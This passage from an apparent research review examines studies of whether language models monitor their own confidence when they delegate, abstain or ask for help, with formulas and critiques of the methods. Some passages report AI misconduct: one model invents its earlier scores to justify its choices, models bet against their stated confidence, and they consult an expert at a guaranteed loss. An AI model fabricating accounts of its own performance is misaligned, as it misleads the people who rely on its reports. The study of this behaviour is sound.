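$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even split. After controlling for the surface cues, the correlation between low entropy and answering rather than passing reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. This analysis covers only multiple-choice questions and models that return token probabilities.

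The entropy result suggests that the models' decisions depend on something related to their uncertainty about the answer. It does not show that they represent that uncertainty, since the thermostat-like machine would delegate the same way. Ackerman points out that a model has no direct access to its final token probabilities while it is choosing a token, so the signal would have to come from earlier processing that correlates with those probabilities.

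The signal may also change between the baseline test and the game. When models chose to answer a question, their answer differed from their baseline answer nearly 30% of the time. Reasoning models had usually settled on one option before they answered, so their entropy varied too little to be useful in the correlation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also leaves open whether confidence controls behaviour the same way when models reason explicitly.

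Surface cues often predicted the models' decisions to delegate at least as well as correctness or entropy did. The models also misread many of these cues, since nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher baseline accuracy. For instance, several models delegated more when a factual question asked for a number, although they did better than average on such questions. They seem to rely more on a stereotype of which questions are hard than on information about their own state.

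Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member, so it would have done better if the model had always answered or always delegated. A correlation of 0.3 between delegating and being wrong can help if the threshold for delegating is right. Suppose the model and the teammate are each right half the time and the model delegates half the questions. The model is then right on 65% of the questions it keeps, and the team gets $0.5\times0.65+0.5\times0.5=57.5\%$. With a teammate who is right 70% of the time, the same choices give 67.5%, which is worse than delegating everything.

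### The Second Chance Game

In his other game, Ackerman shows a model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong, and asks for a different one. He does not show the model its earlier answer, which may have been right. A model that could work out what it had answered would change its answer every time.

Some answers change merely because the prompt is different. Ackerman measures this with a neutral prompt, which says that the earlier response was lost and asks the model to choose again. If a model changes a proportion $c_n$ of its answers under the neutral prompt and $c_g$ in the game, its score is

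$$\frac{c_g-c_n}{1-c_n}$$

A model that changed 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game would score 0.375. Always changing would give a score of 1. The best models changed their answers about half as much as they should have. A model that could not tell which of four options it had chosen could still change its answer 75% of the time by picking at random. No model tested came close to that rate.

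Ackerman considers three ways in which a model might change more answers without anticipating its own answer. One is to choose at random, but nearly all the models did better than chance on questions they had previously got wrong. Another is to choose an implausible option, but a model doing this would seldom pick the one with the second-highest baseline probability. In the interim report, GPT-4.1 picked that option in 57% of its changes on GPQA and 71% on the multiple-choice factual questions, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options.

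The remaining strategy is to add noise, which should raise the entropy of the answer probabilities above the baseline. Grok 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking showed such a rise on both sets. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did not. They were the only models to pass all the tests on both sets, which means that none of the rival strategies could explain their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without thinking passed all the tests only on GPQA. The tests for implausible choices and noise require token probabilities, so Ackerman could not apply them to GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1.

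Entropy may rise because the message that a model's answer was wrong makes the leading option less likely, not because the model adds noise. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the message divides the leading option's odds against each of the others by seven. That option falls to 0.73 and the entropy rises from 0.36 to 1.21 bits, but the answer stays the same. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the same change in odds makes the second option the most likely. This would also explain why models were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. Ackerman found that pattern in every model he could check and regards it as unlike human self-simulation.

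Even the three OpenAI models may have achieved their results without representing themselves. A model could solve the question again, assume that the option that looks best was the rejected answer, and choose the next best. It could do the same with someone else's rejected answer, so a useful control would be to tell the model that someone else's answer was wrong. Ackerman does not report this comparison.

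Other work has found little ability of this kind. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) tested whether models could predict properties of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request or find a question difficult. Even the most capable models did poorly, and larger ones were not consistently better. When asked to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, nearly all the models wrote factual questions they could clearly answer.

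### Predicting success before taking on a task

Delegating a question is most useful if the model can decide to do so before working on it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their probability of success before attempting each one. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could use it to solve the task before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable Claude models made better predictions, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

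In a further experiment, each task was a contract that paid \$1 for success and cost \$1 for failure. The payoff rule sets the threshold at 50%. Barkan and colleagues selected the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share $a_1$ of the contracts it can fulfil and $a_0$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract is

$$\tfrac12(a_1-a_0)$$

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and perfect choices earn 50 cents. The models received nine contracts in a row, along with the outcomes of those they had accepted.

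By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, but being more selective let it make use of its existing ability to rank tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero. Every model's average predicted success rate stayed above 50%, even after a history in which about half the attempts had failed.

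Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, though somewhat risk-averse. They conclude that over-optimistic estimates caused the poor decisions. The finding also suggests that the stated probabilities guided the choices, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the models gave an estimate and a decision for each contract in the same running conversation. A decision could follow from the number already in the text, however the model had produced that number.

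Predictions made from a task description can also reflect how hard the task is for anyone, and Barkan and colleagues, unlike Ackerman, did not control for surface cues. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) cites recent evidence that difficulty shared across models drives their confidence. Progress on a task should provide more specific information, because it concerns the model's own attempt. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 software-repair tasks, asking ten models for a new estimate each time they used a tool.

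The extra information helped less than expected. Only four of the ten models separated their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their AUROC at first, but later it also rose on tasks they failed. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others.

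### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

If a model uses its confidence to decide when to get help, it should also consider the quality of the help and the penalty for using it. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, with the option of consulting an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and an incorrect one earned nothing. Consulting the expert deducted a fixed number of points, plus a penalty for waiting. At the highest waiting penalty of 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, so answering the question itself was always better.

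All seven models still consulted the expert at that price, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials. They were nearly as insensitive to the expert's accuracy. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the consulting rate by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. An ideal decision-maker with the models' measured confidence would have consulted 42 to 72 points more often. Yet in every model, lower confidence predicted more consulting. A model can therefore ask for help more often when it is less confident without sensibly comparing the expert's help with answering alone.

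The seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to use stated accuracies and costs to choose between answering and consulting, they took the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Always giving the same response would have scored 50%. You et al. switched off reasoning for these models, so they may have failed partly because they had no space to work through the calculation.

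In another test, eight models either answered TriviaQA questions or requested an answer from a larger model. A simple external rule that chose whichever source had the higher expected score earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did no better with a model's stated confidence in each answer than with that model's average accuracy.

Some newer, larger models have this problem too. A shorter test by You and colleagues covered 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the price that guaranteed a loss, 28 of the 46 consulted the expert at a rate reliably above 5%, and 16 did so more than half the time.

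Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a simpler opt-out test, with 6,000 questions and results for more of the latest models. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones and lose nothing for declining. A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. When the company introduced the test, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. In a more recent version of the ranking, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

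Most of Fable's score comes from knowing the answers, and neither Fable nor GPT-5.5 often declined when it did not know. Fable got 67% of the questions right, so if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 24% wrong and left about 9% without a full answer. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' figures for GPT-5.5 were a score of 20 and 57% right, which implies 37% wrong and 6% without a full answer.

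A model that declines more often does not necessarily assess itself better. On the questions it failed to answer correctly, the small model MiniCPM5-1B gave a wrong answer only 1% of the time, the lowest rate in the ranking. A model that declined every question would do even better, at 0%. To find out whether models decline the questions they would get wrong, Artificial Analysis would have to make them answer those questions too, as Ackerman does in his baseline test.

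### What carries over from tests on animals

*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, by Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), comes closest to copying an animal experiment. They trained AI systems to tell two stimuli apart. Some were reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and others were vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The systems were rewarded for correct choices and punished for wrong ones, but could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the similarity of the stimuli varied.

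They report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty. Their published account is a one-page abstract without figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even a large effect would be ambiguous for the reinforcement-learning agents, because such an agent could learn to avoid stimuli that often bring punishment without monitoring its uncertainty, as the dolphin might have done. In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz recommend methods from animal research to guard against both overstating and understating what AI systems can do. Using those methods on language models requires working out which of the animal controls still apply.

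#### Instructions replace reward learning

Natua learned what the third paddle did from the fish he received, according to Scientific American. Ackerman's models were given the rules and got no feedback on their delegations, so they could not learn during the game which questions to avoid. But post-training may already have rewarded the models for declining certain kinds of question. Ackerman (2026) acknowledges in a conference poster that he cannot fully rule out this kind of trained knowledge.

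He replies that models from many developers succeed, and that they do just as well on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have prepared them for. The range of developers makes a single training recipe an unlikely explanation. The point about obscure facts is less convincing, because obscurity is itself a cue. A model could have learned to hand over questions about people it has rarely read about, without preparation for any particular person.

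#### Models have read about uncertainty

Language models, unlike monkeys, have learned from text about how people behave when they are unsure. Liu and colleagues describe the sceptical view that models' apparent metacognition is a by-product of reproducing complex patterns in their training data. In an opt-out test, a model might decline the questions it predicts a typical person would decline.

Ackerman gave the model a teammate partly to discourage such role-playing, since the teammate's record offers a different guide to which questions are difficult. He compared this Delegate Game with a simpler Pass Game, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost a point and passing earned nothing. Decisions in the Pass Game were more closely related to the model's estimate of how many people would know the answer than decisions in the Delegate Game were. Stated confidence was also generally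 more closely related to surface cues than Delegate Game decisions were. The teammate therefore seems to reduce role-playing, though the cue misuse in the main results shows that some remains.

#### Answering and declining compete as tokens

In You and colleagues' test, the tokens 1 to 4 stood for the answers and 5 stood for consulting the expert. They counted a trial as a request for help if 5 was the most probable of the five. Low confidence can produce that result without any assessment of confidence. Imagine that a model always gives 5 a probability of $q$ and divides the rest among the answers in the same proportions as it would without the option. If its favourite answer would otherwise have had a probability of $z$, it consults the expert when

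$$q>(1-q)z,\quad\text{or}\quad z<\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q=0.3$, the model asks for help whenever $z$ is below 0.43. This is the same mechanism as in the low-level model of an animal with a constant tendency to decline. It would also make a model ignore the expert's price and accuracy. You et al. found that wording changed how often real models asked, so they are not this rigid, but the competition could still account for much of the link between asking for help and confidence.

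Ackerman's main game has the same weakness, because the model can either give an answer or output the token for delegating. He therefore ran a version in which the model first outputs only a decision to answer or delegate, then sees the question again if it decides to answer. The decisions of most of the selected models still correlated with baseline entropy after the controls, but less strongly. Direct competition between tokens therefore cannot explain the whole effect. It may explain some of it, but Ackerman suggests that the correlations could also have weakened because the awkward procedure confused the models.

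This control corresponds to Hampton's choice before the test, and a similar objection applies. The network may begin to compute an answer as soon as it reads the question, and a strong leading candidate could then make the "answer" token more likely without any separate assessment of confidence.

#### Post-training sets a general willingness to answer

Almost all of Ackerman's models delegated more to a better teammate, but some did not always delegate even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of his comparisons, and GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Grok 3 was biased towards delegating. On a question about the video game Terraria, it had given its baseline answer a probability of 0.74. When it had the option to delegate, it passed the question to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right, and added that it would have given the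 same date as before.

Claude Opus 4.1's explanations suggest another source of error. When allowed to write freely, it sometimes invented its score on the earlier questions, once 11 out of 50 and at other times 32 out of 50, and used that score to justify its decisions. Ackerman takes this as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding the model, although an invented explanation does not show what produced the decision.

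A strong general tendency to delegate or to answer can hide a model's self-knowledge because it limits how closely the model's decisions can correlate with correctness. If a model gets half the questions right and delegates only 5%, all of which it would have got wrong, the correlation is only 0.23. GPT-5's weak result may therefore reflect its reluctance to delegate more than its ability to recognise errors. Ranking questions by the probability of delegating would largely avoid this limit, but GPT-5 does not return the token probabilities this requires.

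## Does an internal confidence signal cause a model to abstain?

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, models tended to delegate questions when their answer probabilities were widely spread. Low confidence may have caused them to delegate, but other explanations fit the same correlation. Suppose post-training taught a model to decline questions about obscure award winners, and the model also has little information about them. Its confidence will be low on the questions it declines, but raising its confidence on one of them would not make it answer.

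Low confidence may also be a result of the decision to abstain. If "abstain" is one of five options, any probability the model gives it leaves less for the four answers. With 0.6 on "abstain", no answer can have more than 0.4.

Researchers can address both problems by measuring confidence before the model can abstain, then changing the confidence signal to see whether abstention changes too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does both in a four-phase experiment. Dharshan Kumaran, Nathaniel Daw and three colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-Next-80B, and asked each model to reply with a single number and no reasoning.

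### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice. For example, one question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". In Phase 1 the models had to choose one of the four options, and GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

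The researchers mainly measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen option. They recalibrated these probabilities by raising the temperature until they matched accuracy on 1,000 other questions, which required a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o. In a separate prompt, each model also rated its answer on the ten-class verbal scale.

The early measurement matters because confidence measured in Phase 4, when the models could abstain, already reflects the instruction and, in part, the decision. GPT-4o's abstention in Phase 4 had a correlation of −0.69 with its Phase 1 confidence and 0.63 with the confidence threshold in its instructions. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used Phase 4 confidence instead, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. Phase 4 confidence predicts abstention better because of what it already reflects.

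### Free abstention

In Phase 2, the models saw the same questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Abstention | Accuracy on answered questions | Fitted threshold |
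|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

(The paper gives Gemma and Qwen accuracies of 60.5% and 73.1% on answered questions, but these do not match its own shares of right and wrong answers. The table uses values calculated from those shares.)

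This gain came with a large drop in GPT-4o's right answers, from 637 to 300, while its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134. The tradeoff is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

To estimate how abstention depends on confidence, the researchers fitted a logistic model:

$$P(\text{abstain})=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_C C+\beta_D D),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

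Here $C$ is Phase 1 confidence and $D$ is how easy the question is, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got it right. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

$$C_{50}=-\frac{\beta_0+\beta_D D}{\beta_C}$$

The paper puts this threshold at about 77% for GPT-4o. The transition is gradual. With the fitted slope of −4.87, GPT-4o has a 73% chance of abstaining when its confidence is 20 points below the threshold and a 27% chance when it is 20 points above.

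The 77% threshold is uncertain. It comes from a model that includes predictors besides confidence. The coefficients that the paper lists for confidence alone, $\beta_0=2.746$ and $\beta_C=-4.871$, put the threshold at 56%. The other predictors add little to the fit and should not move the threshold by 20 points, so the two figures are hard to reconcile.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested three rival explanations for abstention: the question's difficulty, how closely it matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and its wording and topic, which they summarised with ten numbers derived from a sentence-embedding model. Confidence had roughly ten times the standardized effect of any of these. The controls are useful but incomplete, because the ten numbers captured only 23% of the variation in the embeddings and could easily have missed a cue such as a person's fame.

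Confidence was the best predictor, but it was not a strong one. The researchers report a pseudo-$R^2$, which compares the fitted model's likelihood $L$ with the likelihood $L_0$ of a model that predicts the same abstention rate for every question:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0}$$

This value would be close to 1 if GPT-4o had abstained exactly when its measured confidence fell below a threshold. Confidence alone gave 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, and all the predictors together gave 0.139. Either the token probability is a poor measure of the signal GPT-4o uses, or abstention depends mostly on something else.

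The models may also have abstained because they judged that none of the options was correct. The researchers warned them that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", although every question had one, and told them to choose 5 if they saw no clearly correct answer. A model that doesn't strongly associate any of the four names with the Rosenblatt Award could sensibly choose 5 for this reason. It would have low confidence on the questions it declined, as the researchers found, without assessing its own knowledge. The Phase 4 prompt omits the warning, and Phase 1 confidence still predicts abstention there, so the warning cannot explain the whole relationship.

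### Steering Gemma towards answering or abstaining

Phase 3 is the main causal test. It requires access to a model's activations, so Kumaran, Daw and colleagues ran it only on Gemma. They first computed a margin for each Phase 2 question,

$$m=\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,4\}} C_i-C_5$$

where $C_i$ is the calibrated probability of answer $i$ and $C_5$ is that of abstaining. From the questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 with high margins and 25 with low ones. The difference between the two groups' average activations, at the last token before the answer, became the high-confidence vector, and its negative became the low-confidence vector. They then added these vectors, at several strengths, while Gemma worked through 500 other questions.

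Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. On average across layers 30 to 40, the strongest low-confidence steering raised abstention to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size. But if the steering vectors had merely disrupted the network, adding and subtracting them would probably not have had opposite effects. Gemma's activations therefore contain a direction that influences whether it abstains.

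It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group. The vector may therefore partly encode a tendency to output "5". The researchers balanced the groups so that the vector would not favour any of options 1 to 4, but they could not do the same for abstaining. They used Phase 2 activations because they reasoned that a steering vector should come from the context in which it is applied. A vector from Phase 1, where there was no option 5, would have better separated confidence from a tendency to output "5".

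Gemma's accuracy under steering also suggests that the vector did not act on a good estimate of correctness. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% right under the strongest low-confidence steering, when it answered a third of them. Its Phase 1 token probability had an AUROC of 0.631 for correctness. Assuming the normal distributions of signal detection theory, answering only the third of questions with the highest token probabilities should give an accuracy of roughly 66%, above the 59.2% it achieved.

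#### What the mediation analysis adds

The researchers next asked whether steering worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision. In a mediation analysis, one estimates how much an intervention changes an intermediate variable, estimates how strongly that variable predicts the outcome, and multiplies the two. The first intermediate variable was the shift in confidence from abstaining to answering:

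$$M_1=\Big[\max_{i\le4} C_i-\max_{i\le4} C_i^{\text{base}}\Big]-\Big[C_5-C_5^{\text{base}}\Big]$$

where "base" marks the values without steering. The second was the change in the fitted probability of abstaining at a given level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for 67.1% of the total effect and the change in the rule for 26.2%. The first figure rose to 71.0% when the researchers controlled for difficulty.

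The mediation result is nearly true by construction. $M_1$ is the steered margin minus the unsteered one. Gemma always outputs its most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the steered margin is below zero. The supposed mediator is therefore a continuous version of the decision to abstain, measured relative to each question's unsteered margin. It would account for much of the effect even if the vector only made "5" more likely. Controlling for difficulty does not fix this. The causal evidence in Phase 3 is the change in abstention under steering, and the mediation analysis adds little to it.

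### Telling the model how confident to be

In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer if it was above a threshold $T$, and otherwise output "5" to ask an oracle for advice. The researchers ran every question at eleven thresholds, from 0 to 100, and added $T$ to the logistic model. For GPT-4o, leaving out the small difficulty term, the threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain is

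$$T_{50}=-97.6+1.80\,C$$

with $C$ now in percent. A calibrated model that followed the instruction would have $T_{50}=C$. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's $T_{50}$ is only 46%, so it abstains half the time when told to answer if it is more than 46% sure. At 54% confidence, it abstains half the time even with a threshold of zero. The multiplier on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

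Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more, and adding Phase 1 confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-$R^2$ from 0.105 to 0.241. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that the model compares a confidence signal with a threshold that instructions can move. The effect of the threshold is clearly causal, because the researchers set it and kept the questions the same. They did not set the confidence, so its link to abstention in Phase 4 is correlational.

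The competition between tokens described in the last section could produce the same pattern. If a higher threshold simply makes "5" more likely, "5" will first overtake the answers on questions where no answer has a high probability. The researchers have some evidence against this explanation. They left out option 5 and found that the relative probabilities of the four answers changed more between phases on questions where the model abstained. In Qwen, for instance, the Phase 1 choice was still the most probable answer on 90.4% of the questions the model answered and 76.7% of those where it abstained. They interpret this as a sign that the models reassess the options before abstaining. But any change of prompt can displace an answer that is only slightly ahead, so the top answer would change more often on low-confidence questions anyway.

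The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the Phase 2 questions. The exclusion is reasonable because so few abstentions leave little to model. However, it means that the claim that confidence predicted abstention in every model covers only models that abstain readily.

The other choice was the wording of Gemma's Phase 4 prompt. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention, so the chosen wording was not an outlier. Selecting a prompt for how much Gemma abstains also does not by itself create a link between abstention and Phase 1 confidence. Still, the results show that Gemma can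 follow a confidence threshold when the prompt is suitably worded but often doesn't, as with the original prompt.

### Two signals that each predict abstention

Token probability and verbalized confidence each improved the prediction of abstention when the other was already in the regression. The table gives figures for Phase 2, and the pseudo-$R^2$ values include the contribution of the controls for difficulty, retrieval and wording.

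| Model | AUROC for correctness: token probability | AUROC for correctness: stated confidence | Pseudo-$R^2$ for abstention: token probability | Pseudo-$R^2$ for abstention: stated confidence | Pseudo-$R^2$ for abstention: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
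| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Most surprisingly, Gemma's stated confidence predicted abstention better than token probability did, even though it was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong answers. In Phase 4, both signals again helped predict abstention in all four models, though in DeepSeek stated confidence raised the pseudo-$R^2$ by only 0.002.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues interpret these results using Fleming and Daw's distinction between first-order and second-order accounts. Token probability comes from the same process that selects the answer. When a model rates its confidence, it takes its earlier answer as input and evaluates it, which Kumaran and colleagues call a structural hallmark of second-order processing. If this evaluation also predicts abstention, the decision to abstain seems to depend on more than the strength of evidence for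 each option. They call the pattern consistent with a second-order account but say it "does not by itself uniquely establish" one.

That caution is justified, because two measures of a single signal can each predict abstention independently. Suppose abstention depends on one internal signal, and each measure equals that signal plus its own noise. If both measures are equally noisy, and they correlate at 0.32 as in GPT-4o, one measure accounts for 32% of the variance in the signal and the two together account for 48%, so each would improve the prediction of abstention.

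The scale of the predictors matters too. Without recalibration, GPT-4o's token probability gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.063, compared with 0.153 with it. The researchers suggest that the recalibrated version is closer to the signal inside the model. They report that the difference remained after they standardized both versions, but standardizing only shifts and rescales a predictor, so it cannot change how well a logistic regression fits. The raw probabilities may have predicted badly because so many were close to 1.

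Gemma's activations suggest that neither confidence measure captures everything that predicts abstention. Activations at the colon just before the Phase 1 answer predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both measures. Controlling for all four answer probabilities and their entropy lowered the AUROC only to 0.75. The extra information did not seem to be about correctness, since a probe trained to detect right answers did not improve the prediction of abstention beyond the two confidence measures. The paper does not identify what the information is.

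### Confidence or readiness to commit?

A follow-up by the same first author gives a different interpretation of stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence without any mention of abstaining. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". For each confidence measure, Kumaran computed

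$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The models without reasoning were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, each tested on two question sets. Ratings on the ten-class scale predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. The median $\Delta$ was 0.13 for these ratings and about 0.02 for token probability. The difference between the measures remained under a neutral prompt without the usual advice to be cautious.

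In Fleming and Daw's second-order account, the evaluator has its own sample of the evidence, so its confidence should contain information about correctness that the first sample lacks. But stated confidence added very little in these models. The verbal ratings uniquely contributed a median of 2% of what the measures together explained about correctness. This makes the second-order account less attractive and gives little support to the earlier paper's suggestion that models might detect errors using information beyond their output probabilities.

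Kumaran acknowledges that a positive $\Delta$ does not prove that the rating measures anything besides correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below a threshold, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, with a median of 0.49 (chance is 0.5). Kumaran argues that if a rating were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither.

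This argument does not rule out the account that Kumaran wants to exclude, in which the model abstains when its noisy rating is below a threshold. In that account, the noise helps determine whether the model abstains, so the remainder should predict abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. The result does show that the rating and the later decision, which came from separate prompts, share something unrelated to correctness. Kim and Kang found that familiar wording influenced ratings, and it could have influenced both the rating and the decision here because both prompts contained the model's answer.

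In Gemma 4, part of this shared component is present in the activations before the abstention prompt. A probe just after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found a stored confidence rating in Gemma 3, predicted the later abstention decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The decision probe reached 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, so features of the question alone do not explain the 0.94.

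Kumaran then made a steering vector from activations on questions with high and low confidence ratings, using prompts with no abstention option, and removed the part it shared with a similar vector for token probability. Steering toward low confidence with the remaining vector increased abstention. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. This answers the objection that the original vector may have encoded a preference for option 5, and it is better evidence that the state behind a model's ratings also affects abstention. However, the ratings only weakly separated right from wrong answers, so the vector may change how readily the model commits to an answer without changing any estimate of whether the answer is correct.

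Kumaran also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. Ratings predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 pairings of model and question set, with a median $\Delta$ of 0.16. These models had their own reasoning in context both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to abstain, so an expression of doubt in that reasoning could have lowered the rating and prompted the abstention. Kumaran did not steer these models, so the causal evidence is limited to Gemma models answering without reasoning.

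The link between confidence and behaviour may also be specific to abstention. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) compared models' elicited confidence with three other kinds of decision. The models often bet against their own stated confidence. They failed to use a search tool when their confidence in an answer was low, and sometimes used it when their confidence was high. When a user challenged them, they defended low-confidence answers and abandoned high-confidence ones. Noise in the confidence ratings could weaken their relationship with behaviour, but it would not make models bet in the opposite direction.

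## How can training make a model look as if it monitors itself?

A model that bets against its stated confidence may have learned the statement and the bet from different parts of its training. Language models learn from text in which people say how sure they are, and from a growing amount of text about language models. Developers then train them on what to say about themselves, and some researchers train them to state confidence. Any of this training can make a model's ratings match its performance, even if the ratings don't depend on how it reached its current answer.

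### Human writing about uncertainty

People write more confidently about familiar topics, such as capital cities, than about obscure ones, such as medieval tax law. A model that learns this habit in training will give lower confidence ratings to its answers on obscure questions. Models are also wrong more often on those questions, so the ratings will separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, even though they only reflect how sure a typical writer would be.

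An experimenter can test whether a model takes its confidence from human writing by asking questions that are hard for people but easy for the model, or the reverse. For instance, a model might reliably recall the boiling points of obscure solvents but miscount the words in a long sentence. If its confidence comes from human writing, it will be too unsure about the solvents and too sure about the counting. Ackerman's Delegate Game seems to reduce the problem by using an arbitrary response that has little precedent in human writing.

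The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a more general version, the gaming problem, in the debate about whether AI systems have feelings. Nobody suspects that an injured animal learned to tend its wound from descriptions of animals in pain. But a system trained on human text might have learned its behaviour from such descriptions, so it can pass a behavioural test without having the state the test is meant to detect, and without any intention to deceive.

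Imitation makes behaviour weaker evidence of self-monitoring. Suppose 90% of systems that monitor themselves and 10% of systems that don't would show some behaviour. Observing it then multiplies the odds that a system monitors itself by nine. If imitation raises the 10% to 80%, observing the behaviour multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

*AwarenessBench* gives models 18 statements from the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. The models rate how often each one applies to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). One statement is about recognising and accepting one's limitations in managing oneself and influencing events. The benchmark treats higher ratings as evidence of greater ability, on the grounds that people and models with limited metacognition typically lack access to the relevant internal states. But a model could give high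 ratings because thoughtful people in its training text describe themselves that way, and the task does not compare any rating with what the model does. The prompt also tells the model that a researcher is studying the self-awareness of language models.

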